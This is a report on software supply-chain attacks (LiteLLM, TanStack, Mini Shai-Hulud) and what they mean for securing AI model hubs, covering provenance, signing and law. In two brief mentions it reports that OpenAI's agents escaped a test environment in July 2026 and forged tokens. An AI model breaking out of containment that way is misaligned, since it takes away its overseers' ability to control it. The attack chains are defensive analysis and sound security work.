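| End of the window | What happened | Time since upload |
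|---|---|---|
| 11:25 UTC | Reported quarantine, which later evidence contradicts | 46 minutes |
| About 13:11 UTC | Quarantine according to PyPI's timings | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| 16:00 UTC | Deletion complete | 5 hours 21 minutes |

The 46,996 downloads were only about 40% of the total. Neither number is a count of victims, because a single company's automated builds can account for hundreds of downloads and not every download ran the malware. One version ran it during installation, but the other ran it only when a program loaded a particular part of LiteLLM.

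PyPI compared the downloads with LiteLLM's usual traffic of roughly 1,700 installs a minute and concluded that 40–50% of installs were unpinned and took the latest version. This is the most useful number in the episode for anyone thinking about hubs, because it measures what users' machines installed rather than what their configuration files permitted.

The discovery was partly luck. The FutureSearch engineer had not deliberately installed LiteLLM; a code editor had started a tool that depended on it. A bug in the malware then launched some 11,000 processes and froze the laptop. The engineer investigated with Claude, which at first mistook the suspicious commands for normal activity. Without the bug, the malware would probably have stayed available for longer.

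### LiteLLM again in October

After the March attack, the company rebuilt its release system with isolated environments and stricter checks. It also adopted PyPI's method of publishing without a stored token, which FutureSearch had said would have prevented the attack, and it may well have. Seven months later, an attacker published malware through the rebuilt system, which in LiteLLM's words "built, signed and published" the malicious release.

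*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the compromise to 27 May, when an employee accidentally put the master key to an internal tool in a public repository. Staff spotted the error, removed the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but never revoked it. On 10 October the attacker used the key to access a token with full control of the company's GitHub repositories, and then collected two engineers' credentials. On 21 October the attacker used one engineer's identity to start a release and the other's to approve it.

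Approval normally required an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule the same week to release fixes faster. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker had enough control to remove the rule anyway, though that would have been more conspicuous.

The malicious version was on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC. The security company Wiz counted around 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*), or about 476 a minute. More users may have pinned their versions since March, or Wiz and PyPI may have counted differently. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

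### What the registries changed, and when

| Date | Change | Relation to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | npm restricts the deletion of packages | Followed left-pad |
| 2022 | npm requires two-factor login for maintainers of its most popular packages | Followed account takeovers in late 2021 |
| April 2023 | PyPI introduces publishing without stored secrets | No single attack |
| January 2024 | PyPI requires two-factor login for everyone who publishes | No single attack |
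| 2024 | PyPI adds a button for reporting malware, and quarantine | No single attack |
| July 2025 | npm introduces publishing without stored secrets | Two months before Shai-Hulud |
| November 2025 | npm removes its oldest type of token | Followed Shai-Hulud |
| February 2026 | npm offers an optional waiting period | Followed Shai-Hulud |
| July 2026 | npm 12 stops running packages' install scripts by default | Followed Shai-Hulud |

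Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code or a hardware key, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. It does little to protect against stolen tokens, because tokens let machines publish without a person present. PyPI had required two-factor login for more than two years when the attacker uploaded LiteLLM with a stolen token. npm had a type of token designed to bypass the second factor, and GitHub began phasing it out only with npm 12, as The Hacker News (2026) reports.

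Registries made stored tokens unnecessary by issuing short-lived ones to a publisher's build system. Hugging Face has done this since June 2026, more than three years after PyPI started. The method is still optional on npm, although GitHub has made it easier to set up for many packages at once (*npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available*, 2026). Robert (2026) objects that the method works only with a few large build platforms and so makes everyone depend on them. LiteLLM's experience in October gives that objection some force, since an attacker who controls the build system no longer needs to steal a publishing token.

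Quarantine blocks a package while the registry investigates. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from people it trusts, and it quarantines a package automatically when the reports carry enough weight. It quarantined telnyx this way, a package compromised in the same campaign as LiteLLM, but only 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report. LiteLLM's quarantine came 1 hour 12 minutes after the first report.

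With a waiting period, a developer's software ignores versions less than, for example, three days old. The malicious versions of LiteLLM were each available for less than three hours, and those of telnyx for 3 hours 42 minutes, so even a one-day wait would have kept all of them out. It would not have stopped the event-stream compromise, which went unnoticed for two months. Waiting also delays urgent repairs, which is why Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, now waits three days for ordinary updates but not for security fixes. According to Robert, pnpm, a rival tool for installing npm packages, has imposed a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026, while npm's own waiting period is off unless the user turns it on.

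Install scripts are programs that run when someone installs a package. Some packages need them to finish setting up, but they also let malware run before anyone has used the package. In June, GitHub announced in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) that version 12 of npm would run these scripts only if the user had approved them. That version was released on 8 July, according to Gooding's *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (2026).

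ChainDrop began spreading through install scripts 27 days later. It could still do so because the new default protects only people who have upgraded. Microsoft's first advice to npm users was to move to npm 12. A rule on the registry's servers, such as refusing an old type of token, applies to everyone at once.

No law required any of these changes. GitHub and the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit that runs PyPI, chose to make them. Maintainers must adopt some of the protections to keep publishing, but others remain optional, including an extra approval step before each release that GitHub (2026) describes as a way to stop a compromised build system from publishing malware.

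Voluntary reform has therefore worked, but often late. PyPI acted without waiting for a disaster. npm's users had known for years that install scripts were dangerous, and pnpm blocked them in January 2025, eight months before the Shai-Hulud attack. npm didn't block them until ten months after the attack.

### Graded expectations in the 2024 principles

In February 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, set out what a secure package registry should do. *Principles for Package Repository Security* (Cable and Steindler, 2024) defines four levels of maturity, from Level 0 (very little security) to Level 3 (advanced). Cable, who worked at CISA at the time, later testified to Congress about AI.

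The levels cover how users log in, what they are allowed to do, what the registry offers, and how the installation tools behave. At Level 1, a registry supports two-factor login and tokens limited to particular packages. At Level 2, it requires two-factor login for critical packages, such as the top 1% by downloads, looks for malware, and stops anyone from reusing a deleted package's name and version. At Level 3, it requires two-factor login for all maintainers, issues short-lived tokens, and supports provenance. Every registry should work towards at least Level 1, while Cable and Steindler call Level 3 "more aspirational", especially for small registries.

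CISA (2024) describes the levels as voluntary, and the agency later said it was working with registries to encourage their adoption. The document was also meant to help registries plan improvements and apply for grants. Its lasting contribution is the idea that expectations can rise with the importance of a package and vary with what a service does. For instance, a registry without user accounts can ignore the rules about logging in.

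Hugging Face would score unevenly. It scans every upload, lets users limit tokens to chosen repositories, and has offered short-lived tokens since June 2026. But in 2025 it was still possible to take over the names of deleted accounts, which is close to what Level 2 is meant to prevent.

A high score would also have given little protection in July. Only two items in the principles deal mainly with the registry's own systems: a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, at Level 1, and periodic security reviews of its infrastructure, at Level 3. The rest concern accounts, tokens, packages and installation tools. That emphasis suits package registries, where publishers have historically been the weak point, but a hub that also opens datasets and runs strangers' applications has much more to protect on its own servers.

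### Which lessons carry over to hubs

| | Package registries | Model and dataset hubs |
|---|---|---|
| File size | Usually kilobytes to megabytes; LiteLLM is about 15 megabytes | Up to hundreds of gigabytes for a model |
| Dependencies | Installing one package can automatically fetch dozens of others | A derived model usually contains its own copy of the weights |
| Inspection | People can read most code and compare a package with its public source | Nobody can read weights or easily rebuild them from a source |
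| Who pays | Sponsors and donors for PyPI; GitHub for npm | Investors and paying customers for Hugging Face |

The lessons about publishers' credentials apply almost unchanged to model and dataset hubs. A write token for Hugging Face is as useful to a thief as one for PyPI, and the case for short-lived tokens is the same. Publishers on hubs also need to revoke every exposed key, since LiteLLM lost control of its releases through a key that its staff had already marked for revocation.

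left-pad has a counterpart as well. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its models from Hugging Face, including a version of Stable Diffusion, a very widely used image generator. Programs that fetched it by name stopped working until their developers switched to a copy.

Pinning ought to be easier for models than for packages. Libraries conflict if they require different versions of LiteLLM, but a program can keep two versions of a model side by side. Model users also rarely need an update within hours, so a waiting period would inconvenience them less. Both measures make sense for a hub whose download functions fetch the latest version by default.

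Waiting would do little good unless somebody found the problem in the meantime. Hostile code in a package usually comes to light within hours, because security companies scan new releases and users notice odd behaviour. Models get less scrutiny. One piece of real malware had been on Hugging Face for three days before Ali and Case's tool caught it, and tampered weights might go unnoticed for months.

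Recovery is harder for the same reason. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared its earlier releases with the source code on GitHub and could declare them clean. Most model publishers have no such reference, because retraining a model is expensive and seldom reproduces the same weights, so they need a digest recorded before the attack. A digest is only a few dozen characters long whatever the size of the model, so it is easy to store even when large files make scanning and extra copies expensive.

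Dependencies also work differently on model hubs than in package registries. The FutureSearch engineer received a malicious version of LiteLLM within six minutes of its upload without asking for it. A developer who fine-tuned a speech model last month has a separate copy of the weights, so an attacker who alters the original today doesn't change the derived model. If the original was already harmful when the developer copied it, correcting it on the hub doesn't change the derived model either. The exception is an add-on that fetches its base model by name each time it loads, and so picks up later changes.

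npm's experience with install scripts resembles the effort to restrict pickle files. In both cases a convenient feature let a download run code, a safer default arrived years later, and some legitimate files stopped working. Enough people rely on the old behaviour that an off switch has to remain, and some of them will use it permanently.

The history of package registries offers much less guidance about an intruder on the hub's own servers. RubyGems was a small volunteer project in 2013, and npm's 2021 flaw had no known victims. The worms are a poor model for such an intrusion because they had to steal credentials from one publisher after another, while someone who controlled a hub's storage could change any file directly.

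The difference in money matters most in deciding how much to expect of a hub. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, and the jobs of the two security specialists who wrote its incident report depend on funding from Alpha-Omega, an open-source security initiative. A small non-profit can fairly treat regular infrastructure reviews as an aspiration, but that is harder to justify for a company that Nvidia has agreed to buy for $12.93 billion, regardless of who should pay for shared infrastructure in general.

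## What can signed provenance prove about a model or dataset?

A digest recorded before a break-in can show that a file has not changed since, but it can't show who made the file or how. Signatures and signed build records supply some of that information, and a few large AI publishers have started to sign their models. However, valid provenance doesn't show that a file is safe. In May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious package versions with valid provenance.

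### From a digest to a public log

Suppose the university laboratory wants the dictation firm to be able to check the laboratory's speech recognition model. The laboratory first computes a digest of each file, usually with SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 64 characters. A matching digest means little if the firm copied it from the same web page as the file, because anyone who can replace the file there can probably replace the digest too.

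A signature links the digest to the holder of a cryptographic key. The laboratory creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. Its software uses the private key and the digest to produce a signature, and the firm uses the public key to check that the signature matches the file. A successful check means that someone holding the private key signed exactly this file. The firm still needs a trustworthy way to learn that the key belongs to the laboratory, and a signature made with a stolen copy of the private key would pass the same check.

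Keeping a signing key safe for years is difficult, so Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces it with a login. The laboratory proves its identity through an existing account, such as an email account or an automated build system. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links this identity to a temporary key and expires within minutes. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the service also records the signature in a public log called Rekor. Anyone can read the log, and old entries are hard to change unnoticed. A thief could still sign as the laboratory, but the laboratory can search the log for signatures it did not make.

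An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact. A provenance attestation describes the artifact's provenance, which SLSA's *Tracks* defines as who built it, what process they used and what went into it. For a software package, it might state that GitHub's build service produced a file with a certain digest from a certain commit. The build service normally signs the statement, so the statement's reliability depends on how well the service can observe the build and whether anyone can interfere with the service.

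### SLSA's build levels

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, is a public standard that grades how trustworthy a build's provenance is. The current version, 1.2, came out in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). Its *Build* track has four levels.

| Level | What it demands | Tampering it targets | Effort needed to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | None | None |
| L1 | A record of how the package was built, possibly incomplete or unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit | Trivial |
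| L2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record, and the user checks that it is authentic | Changes made after the build | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| L3 | The service also stops builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Changes made during the build | A flaw that most attackers could not exploit |

At L2, users who check the provenance will detect a finished package that was swapped on a download server. They may not detect hostile code that was inserted during the build, because the build service signs whatever the build produces. L3 is meant to close part of that gap, and SLSA recommends it for most software releases, though it usually requires major changes to the build service. The judgement that most attackers could not break an L3 service may not hold for long, since it was made before July 2026, when OpenAI's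 agents escaped from a test environment through previously unknown flaws.

Old SLSA claims can be confusing because the standard used a single scale from 1 to 4 before version 1.0. A "SLSA 4" badge refers to that scale, which no longer exists. Version 1.0 dropped the requirements for source code, and version 1.2 brought them back as a separate Source Track, which covers how people write, review and manage code before a build. Two more tracks are still drafts. According to SLSA, one would help detect tampering with the computers that run builds, and the other would record how a project takes in other people's components.

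### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026 an attacker hijacked its release process and published two malicious versions of each of 42 packages. All 84 appeared on npm between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, according to the project's security advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026).

TanStack used npm's method of publishing without stored secrets, which gave its release process permission to publish. The attacker used that permission and did not steal any npm tokens. The provenance named the correct repository and release process, so a user who checked it would have found nothing wrong.

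The malware ran when somebody installed an affected package. It collected cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and the keys that developers use to log in to servers. It then found other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware inside. The attack became known as Mini Shai-Hulud, after the npm worm of 2025, and reached more than 170 packages by the SLSA project's count.

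InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports, from TanStack's own review, that outside researchers noticed the attack within roughly 20 minutes. TanStack's systems had raised no alert. The malware had accidentally broken the project's tests during publishing, and TanStack acknowledged that the attack could otherwise have stayed hidden for much longer. The LiteLLM attack in March also came to light because of a bug in its malware, so the defenders were partly lucky in both cases.

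Removing the packages took longer than finding them. npm's deletion rules, adopted after left-pad, allowed TanStack to delete only some of the malicious versions itself. TanStack marked the affected versions as unsafe and asked npm's security team to take down the rest.

### How the worm reached AI companies

Mistral, a French AI developer, was among the victims. Mistral (2026) traced the problem to one developer's device and found no effect on its wider infrastructure. The worm published ten bad versions of the client libraries that programs use to call Mistral's models, but it did not touch the models themselves. The nine versions on npm did nothing because they referred to a file that didn't exist. The tenth, on PyPI, gathered credentials from Linux machines when a program loaded the library. It was available for a few hours on 12 May.

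A provenance check would have accepted the worm's TanStack packages, but it could have caught the Mistral package that the same worm produced on PyPI. Mistral's source repository contained no commit, version label or release run for that package, according to *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), an entry in GitLab's database of security advisories. Somebody had uploaded it without going through the company's normal release process. A tool that required evidence of that process could have rejected the upload.

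The malware infected two OpenAI employees' computers and copied a limited number of credentials from internal source code. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) discloses that the affected repositories included the certificates the company uses to sign its apps. One compromised signature had therefore put others at risk, because anyone with a working copy of such a certificate could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI found no sign that this had happened, but it replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June.

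After the axios attack in March, OpenAI had already begun introducing a waiting period for new package versions and software to check the provenance of new packages. The two infected computers didn't yet have the updated settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. The waiting period would have been what blocked it, since TanStack's provenance would have passed the check.

The monitoring company Grafana Labs was another victim. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) concludes that the damage was limited to the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

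### What SLSA had and had not promised

Several reports said that the malicious TanStack packages carried valid SLSA Level 3 attestations. In its own analysis, the SLSA project agrees that the attestations were valid but denies that they were Level 3. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and the service that built the packages did not isolate builds from one another or protect the signing identity as Level 3 requires. A Level 3 service would have blocked this attacker's route. The project concludes that "a signed artifact is not necessarily a trustworthy one."

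L2 worked as designed. It stops an outsider from passing off an impostor package as one from TanStack's repository, because the outsider can't get the build service to sign that claim. But at L2 users have to trust every developer who can influence the build, whereas at L3 they trust the build service instead. A project on GitHub can move towards L3 by using a shared release process that somebody else maintains, but its users then have to trust whoever controls that process.

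The standard also doesn't cover whether a project has set up its release process safely, and TanStack's original mistake was in that setup. Even at L3, an attacker who fully controls the code running in a trusted build can obtain provenance that meets every requirement.

Some developers in discussions summarised by InfoQ said that publishing without stored tokens has benefits but also a risk, since whoever takes over the release process can publish every package connected to it. This is how one intrusion could compromise 42 packages in six minutes.

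The SLSA project is right about what its standard promised, though it has an obvious interest in defending it. But users are likely to misunderstand that promise, as the critics say. An attestation names the build service, but users have to find out separately which level that service meets. If professional security writers confused L2 with L3, most developers probably would too.

The analysis suggests adding an alert for release runs that fail but still publish a new version. Both runs that published the malware had failed, so this alert could have warned TanStack within minutes. Standard SLSA tools don't check for this. The analysis also suggests that independent groups rebuild packages from source on their own machines, where a hijacked release process has no effect, and compare the results. Few companies could check every attestation for every component they use, so it suggests that a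 verifier they trust do it once and publish a signed summary.

A project could also require evidence from the Source Track that someone had reviewed each change. That would make it harder to change the source unnoticed, but it would have helped less against the second LiteLLM attacker, who controlled two engineers' identities.

### Signing a model

A model repository may contain dozens of files, with the weights split across several of them, and changing the configuration can matter as much as changing the weights. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the industry body that helped write the 2024 registry principles, has therefore developed a way to sign all the files together. The signing tool computes a digest of every file, lists the digests in a manifest and signs the manifest. To verify the model, the user's software recomputes the digests, compares them with the manifest and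 checks the signature.

The user also has to tell the software whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the user supplies both the publisher's claimed identity and the login service that confirms it. Without this step, a stranger could sign a malicious model under their own name and the software would accept the signature. Publishers who don't want to use Sigstore can sign with an ordinary key pair or their own certificates.

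Google, together with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, announced the first stable version of the tool in April 2025 (Google, 2025). Google promised that users could verify that a model "is exactly the model that was created by the developers". That is true only if the developers signed the model as soon as training finished. In many organisations one team trains a model and another prepares it for release, and a signature added at release can't reveal a change made after training. OpenSSF pointed out at the launch that nothing on Kaggle or Hugging Face showed whether an uploaded model matched what its developers had intended to train.

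Signing is furthest along where one company controls both the models and the catalogue. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its own NGC Catalog as part of publishing, with a separate signature for each version. OpenSSF reports that it has also built signing into Google's Kaggle, working with the hub on ways to sign without making publishing more awkward.

When a publisher signs a commit on Hugging Face, the signature covers the weights indirectly, because the commit contains the digest of each large file. The website shows that a commit is signed, but a program that downloads the files by name doesn't receive this information. Publishers can also upload an OpenSSF signature alongside their model as an ordinary file, though nobody seems to have counted how many do. Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Intel contributed to the signing format, according to OpenSSF, but any given model from these companies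 may be unsigned.

Signing a dataset works the same way as long as its files stay fixed. But the Parquet copies that Hugging Face makes for its viewer have different digests from the originals, so the publisher's signature doesn't cover them. Anyone who downloads one is trusting Hugging Face's conversion.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. When a component is found to have a flaw, a company can search its lists for every product that contains that component. An AI bill of materials adds details such as the base model, the training datasets, their licences and sometimes how the developers tested the model. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software, both have versions that can describe models and datasets.

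If the laboratory's speech model turned out to be compromised, Hugging Face could search these lists for models built on it. But a standard format doesn't by itself fill the gaps in today's documentation, because a publisher who leaves the training data field blank on a web page can do the same in a bill of materials.

OpenSSF plans to work with another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, on including this kind of information in model signatures. The plan covers training data sources, the model's version, the hardware that trained it and whether it complies with given rules. A signature would then show who had made these claims and that nobody had edited them afterwards, but not that they were true. If a publisher left out a dataset it had trained on, the signature would still be valid.

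### Why a model is harder to trace than a program

The best way to detect a compromised build is to repeat it somewhere else. Developers can often rebuild software in minutes, and if the project has made its builds repeatable, the two copies will have the same digest unless one was altered. Developers can also compare a package with its public source without rebuilding it. When an attacker altered Ultralytics, a popular AI library, to install cryptocurrency miners, developers reported that what was on PyPI differed from what they had expected, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

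Auditors can rarely check a model by repeating its training, because training is expensive and seldom gives the same weights twice. A developer can fix the random numbers used in training, but the arithmetic can still vary. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of addition matters. In double precision, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. When thousands of processors add up their results, the order can change between runs, and small differences grow over millions of steps. Two runs without tampering may therefore produce models that behave almost identically but have different digests. An auditor could not tell from the digests whether rounding or tampering caused the difference.

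A build service could instead monitor the training and sign a record of the code, the settings and the digests of the data. This seems practical for a small fine-tuning job on a rented service. But the largest developers mostly train on machines they control, so the organisation signing the record would be the one users wanted to check. Outsiders would have to trust its account of the training, much as they do now.

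Training data is also hard to identify and check. A training set may hold billions of documents that the developer filtered, deduplicated and reweighted several times, and some datasets are only lists of web addresses whose contents change. A developer can take a snapshot and compute its digest to identify exactly what the model learned from. But nobody can read billions of documents, so the digest may correctly identify a dataset that someone had already poisoned. Privacy or copyright may also prevent the developer from sharing the snapshot.

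Each derived model adds a step to verify. Suppose a hobbyist compresses the laboratory's speech model to run on a phone. Every weight changes slightly, so the laboratory's signature no longer applies. The hobbyist can sign the new file, and a careful user can verify both signatures, but neither proves that the second model came from the first with nothing else changed. To check that, the user would have to repeat the compression, which takes far less computation than repeating the training. If someone merges the result with two other models, the user has three histories to check, and any of them may be missing.

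These difficulties match what developers report. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 753 security discussions from Hugging Face and GitHub and sorted them into 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution. Solutions to problems with models and data were scarce and often indirect. The problems people discussed may not be the ones that harmed them most.

### Does the standard download client check digests?

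Most programs fetch files from the Hugging Face hub with its Python client. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, from an older release, shows that an ordinary download stops with an error if the received file is not the expected size, but does not compute a digest. An altered file of the same length would pass, and an attacker can change the values of some weights without changing the length.

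In Xet, Hugging Face's newer storage system, the client requests a file by a digest of its contents, and the server replies with a list of the file's pieces. The code in that release hands the transfer to a separate component and doesn't recompute the digest of the assembled file, though the component may check the pieces. In either case, the client gets the digest from the hub, so an intruder who controlled the hub could supply one that matched an altered file.

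Users can check files separately with a command described in Hugging Face's current guide, *Command Line Interface (CLI)*. The command compares downloaded files with the checksums on the hub and reports an error if any differ, but by default it only warns about missing or extra files. It can check a fixed version, and it also works on datasets and private repositories. The check is a separate step, which suggests that downloading still doesn't include the full comparison.

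This command helps detect a damaged download or tampering with the copy on a developer's machine or a delivery server. It offers no protection if the hub itself is compromised. In that case, the developer needs digests they recorded earlier and stored elsewhere. The comparison takes only a few lines of code, and a server can compute the digest of a 100-gigabyte file in minutes.

### Three checks against four failures

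The dictation firm could rely on the digest Hugging Face shows, on a version it pinned earlier, or on the laboratory's signature. In the table, pinning means that the firm recorded the commit and the digests when it approved the model, and that its software recomputes them. The last column assumes that the firm learned the laboratory's signing identity from the university's website and that its software refuses unsigned models.

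| What went wrong | Digest shown by the hub | Version pinned earlier | Laboratory's signature, checked outside the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger uploads a look-alike under a similar name | Matches the look-alike, so no warning | Existing systems keep the real model; a new user gets no help | Fails, because the stranger can't sign as the laboratory |
| A thief uses the laboratory's token to replace the model | Matches the replacement, so no warning | Existing systems keep the old version | Fails, unless the thief can also sign as the laboratory |
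| An intruder in the hub's back end changes the stored file | The intruder may be able to change the digest too | The altered file doesn't match, so the software rejects it | Fails, because the signature no longer matches the file |
| Somebody poisoned the training data before the laboratory used it | Matches | Matches; the firm keeps the poisoned model | Passes, because the laboratory signed the model in good faith |

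The hub's digest is the easiest of the three methods to use, but it doesn't help in the first two rows and is unreliable in the third. Pinning works much better for a firm that already has a good copy. Its weak points are the first download, when the developer has nothing to compare with, and the next update, when the firm must decide whether to trust a new version.

Of the three, only the signature helps a new user spot a look-alike or an altered file, but this depends on the assumptions above the table. If the software accepts unsigned models, an intruder can get an altered file through by deleting the signature, and if it accepts anyone's signature, a look-alike will pass. The check also has to happen outside the hub, because a compromised hub could show a "verified" badge next to any file. If Hugging Face had signed models with its own keys, an intruder with the access that let OpenAI's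 agents forge tokens in July might have been able to forge those signatures too.

A model with a valid signature can also be out of date. An intruder could withhold a repaired model and keep serving an earlier version, which has a known fault but still carries the laboratory's signature. The firm would need a separate way to learn which version is current.

If an attacker hijacks the laboratory's release process, as happened at TanStack, a new malicious version can carry a genuine signature. Pinning would protect the firm until it chose to update. Before updating, the firm would have to test the new version on recordings whose correct transcripts it already knows. Such tests can miss a rare trigger, but they might detect poisoned training data, which the three checks in the table cannot.

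## What do critical infrastructure and product security laws already require of a hub?

No public list in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom names a model hub as critical infrastructure. Hubs still have some legal duties, mostly in the EU, where security law applies automatically to certain digital services above a set size. American law defines critical infrastructure broadly but attaches few duties to it, and Parliament is about to tighten the British rules.

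### The American definition

Congress defined critical infrastructure in 2001, in what is now 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e), as physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The definition includes "virtual" systems, so a hub could qualify, but "debilitating" is a high bar. An outage at Hugging Face would probably not meet it, since firms that have prepared could get popular public models elsewhere within days. Altered files could do more damage, but they fit "incapacity or destruction" less well, because a hub that delivers them is still running. The wording leaves officials a lot of room to decide either way. Government lawyers could argue that a hub nobody can trust has lost its capacity to function. Opponents could reply that the damage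 would occur in the hospitals and banks that loaded the files, and that the definition already covers those institutions.

In practice, the government mostly treats critical infrastructure as a set of sectors, such as energy, water and financial services. National Security Memorandum 22, which President Biden signed in April 2024, lists 16 sectors and assigns each a lead agency. President Trump ordered a review of the memorandum in March 2025. A replacement could change the sectors or the agencies' tasks, but only Congress can change the statutory definition of critical infrastructure.

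A hub fits best in the information technology sector, whose lead agency is CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Belonging to a sector is a weak form of recognition, because a sector also includes many companies whose failure almost no one would notice.

The memorandum also requires CISA to keep a list of "systemically important entities", which are organisations whose disruption or malfunction could cause nationally significant harm that spreads to other systems. "Malfunction" describes a hub with altered files better than the statute's wording does. The list is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Hugging Face is on it. An older list, under a 2013 executive order, excluded commercial information technology products and consumer information technology services, which might have ruled out a hub.

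In *Congress Presses on Cyber Readiness as Threats Outpace Policy*, Hill reports that witnesses at a 2026 congressional hearing called for data centres and space systems to become critical infrastructure sectors of their own. They cited the economic importance of data centres, the concentration of computing in a few places, and the role of data centres in AI, defence and the power grid. A data centre sector would not necessarily include hubs, because a hub can rent all its machines, and the sector would then cover the company that rents them out. Better physical protection of data centres would also not have stopped the July theft of credentials from Hugging Face's servers, because the intruder did not need physical access.

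### Few duties follow from the American label

Adding a company or sector to the American list does not by itself require anyone to secure anything, because the memorandum gives instructions to federal agencies, not private companies. Some American operators do have binding security rules, but those rules come from other laws. Electricity companies must follow grid security standards that a federal energy regulator approves, and pipeline operators must follow directives from the Transportation Security Administration. No comparable regulator has general authority over the security of websites that distribute software.

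The US government designated election systems as critical infrastructure in January 2017. State officials feared a federal takeover, but the Department of Homeland Security assured them that the designation created no new regulation and that accepting federal help was voluntary.

A designated operator mostly gets help, such as threat warnings, security assessments and a place in the councils where companies and agencies plan together. This help has become less reliable. According to Hill, witnesses said that CISA had lost roughly a third of its workforce and that the government had dismantled the advisory council that gave these discussions legal protection. Industry participants reported that information sharing had slowed or stalled and that some joint work had effectively stopped. A hub that joined now would therefore get less help than an energy company did a few years ago.

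Recent federal action on AI has also relied on cooperation. At a hearing that Hendrix transcribed, Representative Andy Ogles, who chairs the House cybersecurity subcommittee, said that on 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered several departments to design a voluntary framework giving the government early access to advanced models. Ogles wanted CISA to turn that access into practical guidance for operators of critical infrastructure. The order, as he described it, concerns the companies that build models, so it would give a hub no new duty, though a hub might benefit from the guidance.

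### The American reporting rule that is still pending

The main exception to this voluntary approach is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, known as CIRCIA. It has not taken effect, because CISA must first issue a final rule defining who must report and which incidents they must report. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule. Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure* reported a new target of May 2026, which the agency also missed.

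*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA sent the final CIRCIA rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and that it was still under review on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Once the rule takes effect, the companies it covers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

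Nobody outside the government knows whether the final rule covers hubs. The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that the text is not public and the extent of CISA's changes is unclear.

The 2024 proposal would very likely have covered Hugging Face. It applied to any organisation in one of the 16 sectors that was too large to count as a small business, whether or not its own systems were critical. Hugging Face is probably already too large, and it certainly would be under Nvidia's ownership, because the size rules count a company's affiliates. The proposal also covered some technology companies of any size, including those that knowingly supply software or services to the federal government. But many commenters asked CISA to narrow the rule, which might leave hubs out.

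The proposal would also have applied to some of a hub's users. A covered company would have had to report any intrusion into its systems through a compromised hosting provider or supply chain. For example, a power company that loaded an altered model could have had to file a report even if the hub did not.

### NIS2: duties without designation

The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 requires each member state to identify as critical the organisations that provide an essential service and whose failure would have "significant disruptive effects". Officials must consider how many people use the service, which other sectors depend on it, the organisation's market share and whether alternatives exist. A hub would score high on use and market share, but officials could disagree about whether alternatives exist.

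Digital companies get most of their security duties from a different law, the second Network and Information Security Directive (NIS2), so this result matters less than it would seem. NIS2 covers listed types of service if the provider is at least medium-sized, and nobody has to show that the particular company is critical. Medium-sized generally means having 50 or more staff, or both a turnover and a balance sheet above €10 million.

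NIS2 does not list model hubs, so a hub has to fit one of the existing types.

| Type of service | What the law looks for | Does a hub fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Remote, on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources that grows and shrinks with demand | Very likely for hosted models and Spaces; arguable for free file storage |
| Online marketplace | Consumers can make contracts with traders or other consumers through the site | Doubtful, since most downloads are free |
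| Social network | Users connect, share and communicate with each other | Arguable, since hubs have profiles, likes and discussions |
| Online search engine | Users can search, in principle, all websites | No |
| Content delivery network | Servers spread around the world deliver content for others | Applies to the company the hub hires |

The cloud category is the best fit. Hugging Face rents out computing power for running models, which is an ordinary cloud service. Its free storage is harder to classify, but storage is also a computing resource, and the same company provides both using much of the same infrastructure. A hub that only links to files hosted elsewhere, as PyTorch Hub does, would have a better case for falling outside the law.

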